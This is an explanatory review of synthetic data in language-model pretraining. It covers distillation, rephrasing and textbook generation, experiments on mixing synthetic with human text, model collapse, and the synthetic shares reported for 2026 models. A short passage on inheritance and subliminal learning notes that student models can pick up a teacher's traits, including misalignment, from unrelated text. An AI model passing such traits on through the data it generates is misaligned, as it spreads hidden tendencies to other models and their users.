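# Synthetic data in language-model pretraining: how large its share will become, whether models collapse, and what they inherit from one another

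## What is synthetic pretraining data, and what would it mean for it to dominate?

Synthetic pretraining data is text that one language model wrote, wholly or partly, and that developers use to train another. Developers commission some of it by having a model rewrite a web page as questions and answers, or write a textbook chapter on a given topic. Some of it enters the training data by accident, when a web crawler collects pages that a chatbot wrote. Developers want synthetic text because the supply of good human writing is limited while training runs keep growing. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, see it as a possible supplement to human-written corpora and perhaps, eventually, a substitute for them.

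Researchers worry that models trained on model-written text might get worse over time, and that they might pick up the habits of the models that wrote it. How much either problem matters depends partly on how large the synthetic share becomes, and "share" can mean several things.

### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short strings that may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which in English average roughly three quarters of a word. Tokenizers differ, so the same document can have more tokens for one model than for another. Partly for this reason, *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), on models for the languages of India, counts available text separately from text used in training.

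Pretraining is the first and by far the longest stage of training. The model processes trillions of tokens and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, to make the actual next token more probable. The Korean company SKT pretrained its model on about 8.2 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Poolside, which builds coding models, used more than 30 trillion for the two models in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026).

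Post-training turns this text predictor into a model that follows instructions. Poolside first fine-tuned its models on worked examples in three passes of about 40 billion tokens each, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Fine-tuning used less than half a percent as many tokens as pretraining.

Mid-training lies between pretraining and post-training, and developers disagree about where. Kang and colleagues describe it as a separate stage after initial pretraining, in which Meta used synthetic reasoning data. Poolside counts its mid-training, which used about 60 billion tokens of chat, reasoning and coding data, as part of post-training. Arcee uses the term for a shift towards better and more specialised data within pretraining. The larger of the two data mixes in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) has three successive stages of 13 trillion,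 4 trillion and 3 trillion tokens.

Disagreement over whether later training phases count as pretraining affects any figure for the synthetic share, because developers tend to put instruction-style text, much of it machine-written, into those phases. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) raised such text from 3.5% of the mixture in their main phase to 8.5% in the next.

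### Teachers, students and distillation

When one model learns from another's output, the first is called the student and the second the teacher. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) defines distillation as training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs. Distillation has two forms, which differ in how much of the teacher's output the student sees.

Suppose the teacher is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns a probability of 90% to "Canberra", 8% to "Sydney" and 2% to everything else. In hard-label distillation, the teacher generates one token, usually "Canberra", and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. In soft-label distillation, the student trains on all the probabilities, so a single example also shows that "Sydney" is the most likely wrong answer.

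The mathematics shows how close the two forms are. Write p(y) for the teacher's probability of token y and q(y) for the student's. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss:

- hard-label loss: −log q(y), for the one token y that the teacher wrote
- soft-label loss: −Σ p(y) log q(y), summed over all possible tokens

If the teacher samples from its unaltered probabilities, the soft-label loss is the average of the hard-label loss over many samples. The sampled text therefore carries the same information about the teacher as the probabilities do, but with more noise, so a student needs many more examples to learn it.

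Pretraining on synthetic text is hard-label distillation in this sense. The model that writes the text, called the generator, is the teacher. The teacher and student can come from different companies. SKT, for example, generated its new synthetic data with both its own models and other developers' open models.

### Rephrased, seeded and invented text

Synthetic texts differ most in how much of their content comes from a human-written document. In rephrasing, nearly all of it does. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, NVIDIA researcher Tramel (2026) gives the example of a sentence reporting that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The generator rewords the sentence but keeps the state, year, amount and proportion.

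The change of form can be larger than that. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) prompted generators to rewrite web pages as FAQs, tables, step-by-step tutorials and math word problems with solutions. Machine translation also belongs in this category, since it keeps the content and changes the language. It also makes labels easy to misread. In the Indic report, "native-script" data means text in an Indian writing system, and much of that text is machine translation.

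A generator can also use a human text as a seed for something the text does not contain. Tramel describes an NVIDIA pipeline that starts with a science passage, for instance on the Diels–Alder reaction in organic chemistry. A model reads the passage and writes a hard question inspired by it. A model then answers the question and spells out its reasoning without access to the passage, so the answer comes from what the model already knows, though the topic came from a human author. An encyclopedia article can also serve as the seed.

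At the far end, the generator writes from scratch, which in practice means from a topic or a few words. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) calls this the generator-driven approach and cites Cosmopedia, an open collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that a model wrote on a predefined set of topics. Some human material remains even here. Cosmopedia's prompts drew on web text, and when Kang and colleagues had a model write "textbooks", they gave it keywords sampled at random from a web crawl.

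These categories overlap. A word problem based on a news story keeps the story's figures but adds a calculation that nobody had written down. Developers also sort their data by other criteria, such as the number of steps in the pipeline. By Poolside's order-of-magnitude figures, single-pass rewriting contributed about a trillion tokens to its corpus, while each of its more elaborate methods contributed tens or hundreds of billions. Rephrasing supplies most of the synthetic text because it takes little enough compute to run on whole web crawls.

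### Text made on purpose and text swept up in a crawl

Developers who generate synthetic text know which model wrote it and from what prompt, so they can count it, filter it or leave it out. They have none of this information about machine-written text in a web crawl, and they usually report it together with human pages as "web" or "natural" text. The reported share of human text in a training mix is therefore an upper limit on the actual share. Developers who rephrase crawled pages may also be unknowingly rephrasing another model's output.

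European disclosure rules keep these two sources apart. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has one section for data that a developer crawled from the web and another for synthetic data that the developer made or ordered for training. A publicly available dataset goes in a third section, even if a model wrote all of it. The definition in California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), is narrower. It describes synthetic data generation as a process that uses seed data to create artificial data with some of the seed's statistical characteristics. This fits rephrasing well but is a poor fit for a textbook written from a one-line topic.

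Neither set of rules requires developers to disclose what percentage of their training data is synthetic. The Commission does not ask for the exact mix of sources, and California asks only whether a developer used synthetic data generation. Anyone who wants to know the percentage must rely on what developers choose to publish.

### Four readings of a share

A developer with 10 trillion tokens of human text could pick out 2 trillion and have a model rephrase each document in that subset four times, at its original length. The rewrites would add 8 trillion tokens, making the corpus 18 trillion tokens and 44% synthetic, but they would add almost no new facts.

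Assuming equal length makes only a small difference. In *From Data to Device* (2026), which covers a small German-first model, rephrasing shrank 83.93 billion tokens to 73.33 billion, probably because the rewrites dropped repetition and chatter. At that ratio, the synthetic share in the example falls from 44% to 41%.

Synthetic data's share of a stored corpus can differ from its share of the tokens a model trains on, because developers repeat some sources and skip others. Both the choice of text and the number of repetitions affect what the model learns. Droste and colleagues document this unusually well. They used the best web text and the synthetic tiers for two to six epochs (passes over the data) and left out the middling web text. Their first phase began with about 16.35 trillion raw tokens, or 23.05 trillion after repetition, and the training run used about 20 trillion of those. One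 collection of synthetic science and reasoning text, repeated five times, made up about 1.7% of the raw tokens and 5.9% after repetition. Forecasters make similar adjustments for quality and repeated passes when they estimate the effective stock of human text, meaning the amount of public human writing that is usable for training.

The pretraining mix lists a model's data sources and the share of training tokens drawn from each. It is the best single guide to what the model learned from, but it needs careful reading. For Laguna XS.2, Poolside had about 4.4 trillion generated tokens available, roughly 16% of its 27 trillion unique tokens if that total includes the generated ones. Synthetic text made up about 13% of the training mix. The published mix also has a row labelled "Synthetic/code-text" at 25.4%, but this is a broader grouping and should not be mistaken for the synthetic share. The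 largest row, raw code, is 30.6%, so a source can be the largest in a mix while supplying well under half of it.

Compute gives another reading. Tramel estimates the total with a simple formula:

C = 6 × P(train) × D(train) + 2 × P(gen) × D(gen)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model being trained or in the generator, and D is the number of tokens trained on or generated. Training thus takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and generation takes two. Generating 1.9 trillion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 15% as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion. This estimate leaves out the compute for reading the source text, which would roughly double the generation compute when a rewrite is as long as its source. The proportion still shrinks as the model being trained gets larger, because a small generator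 can produce data for a very large model.

The last reading, the share of information that no human wrote, is the hardest to measure. The only such information in a faithful rewrite is its mistakes. Text that a model writes from memory mostly restates what people wrote elsewhere, along with some invented claims, true or false. Models can also work out results that nobody has written down, for example in programming and mathematics, where a developer can run the code or check the proof.

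Suppose the developer in the example trains an 8-billion-parameter model, making one pass over the human text and two over the rewrites, which a 12-billion-parameter generator produced. Tramel's formula then gives these readings.

| What is counted | Synthetic part | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the corpus | 8 trillion | 18 trillion | 44% |
| Tokens seen in training | 16 trillion | 26 trillion | 62% |
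| Compute for generating the text | 1.9 × 10²³ operations | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 13% |
| Compute for generating the text and training on it | 9.6 × 10²³ operations | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 67% |
| Facts that no human wrote | mostly errors | all facts in the corpus | near zero |

Synthetic data dominates this model according to some rows of the table and is barely present according to others, so a forecast that it will "dominate" is vague unless the forecaster specifies which row they mean.

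### Priors, collapse and inheritance

The rewrites add few facts, but they add 8 trillion tokens of one generator's vocabulary, emphasis and tone, which come from the generator's prior. In statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to each possible answer before seeing the evidence. Bayes's rule multiplies it by how well each answer fits the evidence, so the weaker the evidence, the more the result depends on the prior. More loosely, a model's prior is its set of default tendencies. If a prompt asks for a story about a doctor and gives no other details, the model still has to choose a name, a city and a mood, and it tends to choose the same ones repeatedly.

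Both senses concern what a model tends towards before it takes the data or the prompt into account. A generator's prior affects little more than the wording when it rephrases the sentence on Californian electricity, but determines almost all the content when it writes a textbook chapter on energy from a single keyword.

Model collapse is degradation over successive generations of models that train on model output, and it begins with the loss of rare content. Xie and Hu write the training data in round t as a blend:

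D(t) = (1 − λ) × D(0) + λ × p(t)

D(0) is the distribution of human text, p(t) is the distribution of the current model's output, and λ is the synthetic share of the training data, which may change from round to round. A sequence of models trained on earlier models' output is called a self-consuming loop. In each generation, developers can either replace the old data with the new synthetic data (replacement) or add the synthetic data to what they already have (accumulation).

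Inheritance concerns traits, which are measurable tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as a preference, a tone or a form of misalignment. A student model can acquire a trait from text that displays it, or from text whose content is unrelated to it, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. Xie and Hu point out that subliminal learning needs only one round of distillation, whereas collapse unfolds over several. A lineage is a chain of models in which each produces training data for the next, and a trait may pass down it.

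Models collapse when they lose accuracy and variety over successive generations. A student model can also inherit many of its teacher's tendencies, harmless or harmful, without becoming less capable.

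## How is synthetic pretraining text made, and does it work as well as human text?

Researchers compare synthetic with human text by training otherwise identical models on each and testing both. One common test is validation loss, the average of the loss −log q(y) over human-written text the model has not seen; lower is better. The other is accuracy on benchmarks, most of which are sets of questions with known answers. The two tests can give different rankings, because training on questions and answers may raise a benchmark score without improving the model's predictions of ordinary prose.

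### From textbooks to rewritten web pages

The first well-known synthetic training sets drew mainly on information already stored in the model that generated them. In 2023, Eldan and Li trained very small models on simple stories written by GPT-4, and Microsoft soon trained its phi models on synthetic textbooks. Phi-1.5 had only 1.3 billion parameters but matched the scores of much larger models, according to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company Pleias. Cosmopedia reproduced the method using an open model to generate the text. Microsoft added curated web text back into the training data for later phi models.

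Text of this kind takes a lot of computation to generate, because a model that writes from memory has to be large enough to know the subject. According to Niklaus and colleagues, Cosmopedia's roughly 25 billion tokens took more than 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). The text also gets monotonous when every prompt asks for a textbook.

Rephrasing takes less compute because the source page supplies the facts. In 2024, Maini and colleagues introduced Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training (WRAP), which used a fairly small generator and mixed the rewrites with ordinary web pages. *BeyondWeb: Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), from DatologyAI, reports that WRAP made pretraining more than three times faster.

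In an example from Kang and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote a shop listing for a Porsche 911 intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine. One prompt turned the listing into a short Wikipedia-style article, and another turned it into questions and answers. According to the listing, the part has 100% more cooling area than the stock unit. In the questions and answers, the stock unit's own cooling area is given as "100% more cooling area than the stock unit". The model kept most of the facts but garbled some of them.

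Their textbook method kept much less of the source. A model drafted an outline for a ten-chapter book from a web page and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline was for a book about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, with a chapter of injury updates. The model wrote that chapter without the web page, so it could only guess at the injuries.

NVIDIA rephrased much more text for Nemotron-CC, about two trillion tokens. It used five prompts to produce question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases, lists of facts and textbook-like passages. BeyondWeb uses a wider range of formats and styles and starts from pages that DatologyAI selected for quality.

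DatologyAI reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb data needed 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy that the web collection RedPajama gave after 180 billion, a speedup of 7.7 times. The speedup over the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC was 2.7 times.

Both figures probably overstate the benefit of synthetic text. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and it has not released the BeyondWeb data, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. RedPajama is a weak baseline because it has had very little filtering. BeyondWeb's source pages came from a better web collection, so some of the gain comes from choosing good pages rather than from rewriting them. The speedups also leave out the compute used to generate the text.

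### Mixing synthetic and human text

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran the broadest test by number of models, training more than 1,000 with over 100,000 GPU-hours. The main experiment compared ten data mixes. One was entirely web text from an unfiltered crawl. The other nine contained Wikipedia-style rewrites, question-and-answer rewrites or textbooks, each at 33%, 67% and 100% of the mix. A single 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the synthetic text. The models trained on these mixes had between 100 million and 3 billion parameters and saw up to 200 billion tokens. Kang and colleagues measured their validation loss on English text from 15 sources, including books, court opinions, film subtitles and Wikipedia.

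To compare the mixes at sizes they could not afford to train, Kang and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each:

L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

L is the validation loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grows. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. They also fitted simpler versions that drop one term, either for a fixed model size or for a fixed amount of data. These predicted well just outside the fitted range. A formula fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. One fitted on models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the 3-billion-parameter results to within 0.30%.

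For models with 1 billion parameters, the results were as follows.

| Synthetic text | 33% of the mix | 67% of the mix | 100% of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web pages, both styles | better than web text alone | about as good as 33% | no better than web text alone |
| Textbooks | better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens | worse than web text alone | much worse than web text alone |

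At the larger data budgets, a model trained on a mix containing one-third rephrased text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than a model trained on web text alone. Synthetic textbooks did the most harm when the total amount of data was small, raising loss on many of the test sources. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a pattern that theories of model collapse predict, although the models they trained were only one generation removed from human text.

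Using 67% rephrased text was marginally better than using 33% with more data, but marginally worse with larger models. The advantage of using one-third textbooks also shrank as the models grew.

The fitted values of E are less convincing because E describes models and datasets of infinite size, far larger than any that Kang and colleagues used. E was lowest for a mix with one-third Wikipedia-style rewrites and highest for web text alone and question-and-answer text alone. By this measure, even textbooks alone would eventually beat web text, although they did much worse in the actual runs.

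The choice of baseline matters more, because much of an unfiltered crawl is spam, menus and broken text, and a model that rewrites such pages as clear articles also cleans them up. Ordinary filtering would do some of this cleaning with far less compute. The experiment therefore shows that rewriting improves raw web text, but not how much it would improve well-filtered web text.

### Formats and sources

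Niklaus and colleagues, most of them at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, used a stronger baseline, a carefully filtered web collection called DCLM. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, normally half rewritten text and half filtered web text, and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks. Training on DCLM alone gave an average of 13.77 out of 100.

Most kinds of rewriting failed to beat DCLM. Of eight prompts from earlier work, only NVIDIA's prompt for varied questions and answers beat it, scoring 14.58. Two of the others came from the BeyondWeb paper and were for continuing or summarising a page. DatologyAI had used them as simple baselines, so their failure is weak evidence about BeyondWeb itself. Four new formats also beat DCLM: math word problems (15.31), tables (14.83), FAQs (14.45) and tutorials (14.30).

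The gains were uneven. Tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension benchmark by nearly 19 points but lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense guesses about how a passage continues, from 9.25 to 7.66. The table prompt also asked for a question and answer about each table, so the student model trained on text similar to the reading-comprehension test. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing good pretraining data with data that happens to share a benchmark's format.

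Mixing in human text still helped. When Niklaus and colleagues trained on synthetic text alone, the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32 and the score for FAQs fell from 14.45 to 13.12, both below the score for DCLM. Only the math problems beat DCLM without human text. The losses were mainly on commonsense and language-understanding tasks.

The human text in the mix also mattered more than the quality of the pages that the generator rewrote. Good web text alone scored 11.82 in this setup. Replacing half of it with tutorials based on poor pages raised the score to 12.99, and tutorials based on good pages raised it to 14.30. DatologyAI found a smaller difference, with benchmark accuracy of 49.2% for rewrites of good pages and 48.6% for rewrites of ordinary pages. Rephrasing can therefore turn pages that developers would otherwise throw away into usable training text.

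### Why rewriting can beat repeating

A developer who runs short of good human text can train on it several times or have a model rewrite it. Repetition works nearly as well as new text for up to about four passes, but the benefit drops quickly after around 40. With each pass, the model can lower its training loss by memorising the exact wording of a page, which doesn't help it predict other pages. A rewrite keeps the facts and changes the wording, so the model gains more from learning what the versions have in common.

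DatologyAI compared repeating web text with adding a rewrite of it, training 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text averaged 45.5%. Models trained once on those tokens and once on a rewrite of the same pages averaged 49.2%. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of web text without repetition averaged 46.2%. Because the rewrites beat new human text, they must do more than prevent memorisation. Part of the gain probably comes from denser text, since plain summaries also beat repetition by more than a point.

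Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on compute. Tuning the number of passes over the text and the safeguards against memorisation brought the validation loss down to 3.55. Adding up to 32 rewrites of every page then lowered it to 3.41. They estimate that a model trained without rewrites would need 1.48 times as much human text to do as well. The loss fell on ordinary web text even though all the rewrites were in the style of Wikipedia.

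Loss stopped improving at around 32 rewrites per page. Kim and colleagues got further by joining everything that came from one page into a single long document, a "megadoc", instead of shuffling the pieces. They built megadocs in two ways:

- **Stitched rephrasing** puts all the rewrites of a page one after another, with the original page last. This was equivalent to 1.64 times as much human text.
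- **Latent thoughts** cuts the original page into pieces. At each cut, the generator writes a passage of reasoning that leads from the text before it to the text after it. This was equivalent to 1.80 times as much, so the 200 million tokens did the work of 360 million.

Megadocs helped mainly because the student could train for longer before it began to memorise its training data. The best megadoc runs took about five times as many training steps as the best runs with shuffled rewrites. When Kim and colleagues trained on megadocs with the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, megadocs still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of rewrites.

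Another possible explanation for all these results is that the student simply learned some of what the generator knew. The generator in Kim and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B, had already trained on far more text than the student. Kim and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the results, because a student five times larger gained more from the same synthetic text, even though it should have had less to learn from Llama. They are more worried about this possibility with latent thoughts, where the generator adds its own reasoning.

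Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, removed the outside teacher. Their method has three steps:

1. A search program finds pairs of related documents in the training set, such as a research paper and code that implements it.
2. A model already pretrained on the same set learns to write the second document of each pair, given the first. Training maximises the sum of log p(d₂ | d₁) over all pairs.
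3. This model reads documents from the training set and writes a new, related document for each. A fresh model then trains on the real and synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats documents as independent of one another, so it makes little use of the links between them. Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a shared concept c behind both documents:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc

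To write d₂ well, the model has to infer the subject of d₁ and then write something new about it. For example, the model used one person's notes on coffeehouses in San Diego to write an essay on espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city's coffee with New York's.

The students had 3 billion parameters. Those trained for 200 billion tokens on 10 billion tokens of repeated human text averaged 47.66% accuracy on question-answering benchmarks. Adding synthetic documents raised accuracy by 2.32 points, and using 20 times as much unique human text raised it by 5.54, so the synthetic documents gave 42% of the gain from new human text. In a run of 1 trillion tokens, with 50 billion tokens of human text, they gave 48% of the gain (0.84 of 1.73 points), though here the comparison model had only about ten times as much unique text. The synthetic documents helped less in this longer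 run when measured by validation loss. Perplexity, which is derived from the loss, fell by 0.02 on one set of web pages, compared with 0.12 with new human text.

These gains came without any outside knowledge, so distillation from a stronger model cannot explain them. Processing a dataset cannot add information about the world to it, but one round of training does not extract everything the dataset contains. An automated check found factual errors in 1.8% of real documents, compared with 15.1% of synthetic documents at the smaller scale and 8.7% at the larger scale.

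### How much of the mix should be synthetic?

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 further models to find the best share of synthetic text, trying ten values between 0% and 100%. For Wikipedia-style rewrites, the best share was about 30% at every scale. For question-and-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. For synthetic textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale. They tested no values between 20% and 50%, so the 30% figure is approximate. Other experiments suggest different shares.

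| Study | Situation | Test | Best or chosen synthetic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | unfiltered web text, one pass | validation loss | about 30% for rephrased text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | filtered web text | benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 billion human tokens, run of 200 billion | both | 37.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | 50 billion human tokens, run of 1 trillion | both | 12.5% |
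| Kim and colleagues | 200 million human tokens, unlimited compute | validation loss | 75% for rewrites, 90% for megadocs |

The use of different tests probably explains much of the gap between 30% and 60–80%. A model's validation loss on human prose rises as it drifts from human style, while its scores on question benchmarks improve with practice on questions, tables and worked solutions. The prompts, generators and web text also differed. Niklaus and colleagues found that results varied little across a wide range of shares, and that every share from 10% to 90% beat the baseline, so missing the best share may make little difference.

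A shortage of human text pushes the synthetic share up. Kim and colleagues had so little of it that more passes over it would have done harm, so rewrites filled most of their run. Yang and colleagues had one human token for every 20 in the run at both scales, yet settled on a very different share at each. The best share therefore depends on the whole training recipe, not only on scarcity, and a figure from one study does not carry over to another.

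### Why a better generator may not give better data

For rephrasing, larger generators stop helping at a surprisingly small size. DatologyAI had Llama models of three sizes rewrite the same text. Models trained on the rewrites averaged 47.3% with the 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with the 3-billion and 49.2% with the 8-billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama beat a 3-billion one, but that a 70-billion one was no better for question-and-answer rewrites and consistently worse for Wikipedia-style ones. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, Gemma generators larger than 1 billion parameters brought no further improvement, and the 27-billion version produced slightly worse training data than the 1-billion one.

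Rewriting a page requires reading comprehension and the ability to follow instructions, but not knowledge of the subject, so a generator that can already do the task reliably gains little from extra knowledge. How large the generator must be depends on the instruction. Niklaus and colleagues found that an elaborate prompt, which tells the generator to analyse the page and plan before rewriting it, worked better with a 4-billion-parameter model than with a 1-billion-parameter one.

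A model's general ability is also a poor guide to how well it generates training data. DatologyAI compared four generators with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo 2 had the lowest benchmark scores but produced the best training data, although models trained on the four generators' data differed by only about one point.

Even a very reliable generator can produce worse training data if it writes the same way every time. Niklaus and colleagues used two models of equal size, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, to generate math word problems. In a sample of 1,000, every Qwen3 text had a proper problem and solution, while only 68% of the SmolLM2 texts had a complete solution. Models trained on the SmolLM2 texts nevertheless performed better. Of the Qwen3 texts, 115 began with identical wording, which the researchers call "template collapse", whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. SmolLM2 had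 also been trained on rewriting tasks, which may account for part of its lead.

None of this should apply when a generator does calculations or writes from memory, because its accuracy or knowledge then limits what the student can learn. For arithmetic exercises, Pleias replaced its usual 12-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one that was more accurate at mathematics.

### Training on synthetic text alone

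Pleias went further and trained models on synthetic text alone. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens and was built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some cookery pages and a few documents on other subjects. About 50,000 of the Wikipedia articles come from a list of "vital" articles that the site's editors maintain, and the rest cover law, medicine and chemistry.

*It's All Training* describes a two-stage pipeline. In the first stage, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote training examples in about 81,000 calls, and Pleias used those examples to fine-tune smaller models. One learned to write questions about a passage, and another learned to write reasoning and answers.

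In the second stage, the smaller models did most of the writing. For each passage, a program randomly picked the kind of question, its difficulty, the type of user and the language, and the question model wrote a question to match. A search program then found the most similar other passage. The answer model received the question and both passages, and wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. The pipeline did this 100 times for every passage. In a fifth of cases the question was absurd, ambiguous or impossible to answer from the passage, so that the student would also see refusals and corrections. Separate pipelines added arithmetic, creative writing, editing and other tasks.

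The resulting models can answer questions straight after pretraining. To test the data, Pleias trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one on SYNTH, one on Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents. The last two needed brief fine-tuning to produce valid answers. On multiple-choice questions, the SYNTH model scored 42.2%, compared with 26.1% for the Wikipedia model and 25.1% for the PDF model. On open questions, the scores were 24.3%, 10.2% and 13.5%, respectively.

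The comparison has three weaknesses. The other two models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the test hardly measured what they knew. SYNTH contains billions of tokens of questions and answers, while the fine-tuning data for the other two models contained about 100 million. Training took similar compute for all three models, but adding SYNTH's share of the compute used to generate the data brought its total to 2,379 GPU-hours, against roughly 1,000 for each of the others.

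Pleias also trained a model on SYNTH's questions and answers without the reasoning. Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, at 41.8%, but accuracy on open questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. The largest losses were on tests of nuclear engineering (10 points) and truthfulness (9.1 points), while recall of facts stayed about the same. Pleias trained only one model of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

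The main weakness of the SYNTH models is broad knowledge. They did poorly on benchmarks that draw on the wider web, such as one on geography. Pleias tested its largest model on people and things inside and outside the source articles. The model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion for each token. On subjects from the source articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were correct. On other subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were correct. A web-trained model that uses a similar number of parameters per token declined 7% of the time on those other subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct.

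Niklaus and colleagues rated SYNTH much less favourably. It scored 10.03 in their tests, below Cosmopedia (10.33) and well below DCLM (13.77). Their student model completed short texts without reasoning first, whereas Pleias let its models reason and tested them in the chat format they had trained on. SYNTH looks much better as preparation for a small question-answering assistant than as a general substitute for web text.

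### What small models can show about large ones

Most student models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the longest runs used 1 trillion tokens. Commercial developers train on many times that amount, but small experiments are the only practical way to change one thing and keep the rest constant. At this scale, Niklaus and colleagues could do 72 runs with different random starting points. They found that chance moved the scores by less than half a point, while synthetic data raised them by about five. Several groups agree that rephrased text works best alongside human text, and that a small generator is enough for simple rewriting.

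The studies differ on how the benefit changes with model size. Kang and colleagues' formulas imply that larger models tolerate less synthetic text. BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama stayed at about 7 points for models from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues found that larger student models gained more. Extending any of these trends to a model with hundreds of billions of parameters is guesswork.

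Another difficulty is that in most of these experiments the generator had trained on far more text than the student, and a company building the world's strongest model has no such generator. Niklaus and colleagues found that a 1-billion-parameter generator still helped a 6.2-billion-parameter student, but that student had trained on only 21 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues' method, in which the model learns from its own training set, is the closest match to a frontier developer's position. It worked at both scales, though the absolute gains were smaller in the longer training run.

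The tests are also narrow. Small models cannot carry out long software projects or research tasks, so these experiments cannot show whether synthetic text helps or harms performance on them. Most of the benchmarks cover school science, common sense and reading comprehension, and their average scores would barely change if a model lost rare knowledge.

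## How much of today's pretraining data is synthetic?

Among large models whose developers publish a usable figure, synthetic text makes up between about an eighth and just under half of the pretraining data. The two highest shares are in Arcee's Trinity Large and in K2-Horizon, a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a 20-trillion-token mix. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens out of 22 trillion.

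Other developers describe their data in ways that make the synthetic share harder to work out. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) divides its corpus into natural, semi-synthetic and fully synthetic parts. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) puts human-written and rephrased web pages in one category. *Motif 3* (2026), from the Korean company Motif Technologies, gives the proportion of its data that came from NVIDIA.

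| Report | Date | Pretraining tokens | Synthetic tokens | Synthetic share | Kind of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* | 2026 | 17 trillion, sampled from a 20-trillion mix | over 8 trillion generated | about 40%, if all of it entered the mix once | rephrased web pages (6.5 trillion), multilingual text (1 trillion), code (0.8 trillion) |
| *K2-Horizon*, four models | 2026 | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion | about 45%, before counting borrowed data | worked solutions, rewrites, texts written from retrieved documents |
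| *K2-Horizon*, largest model | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | about 7 trillion (estimate) | about 45%, before counting borrowed data | the same |
| Poolside's Laguna XS.2 | 2026 | 27 trillion unique | 4.4 trillion available | about 13% | mostly rewritten web pages |
| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 2026 | 17.5 trillion | 0.3 trillion from two of several pipelines | about 2% from those two | rewritten mathematics and programming pages, new problems |
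| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | about 20 trillion | unknown | unknown; human and synthetic web pages together are 49%, later 38% | rephrased web pages, instruction-style text |
| *Motif 3* | 2026 | 12.5 trillion | unknown | unknown; 70% is NVIDIA data, human and synthetic | questions and answers, reasoning, NVIDIA's synthetic text |

The token counts are only roughly comparable, because each developer uses its own tokenizer. Motif's tokenizer fits more text into each token, and the company estimates that its 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers.

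Arcee's 40% also assumes that all 8 trillion tokens DatologyAI generated went into the mix, but Arcee does not state how many did. Arcee trained on 17 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, which does not change the share because it sampled the three phases of the mix in proportion. Nearly four-fifths of the generated text is rephrased web pages.

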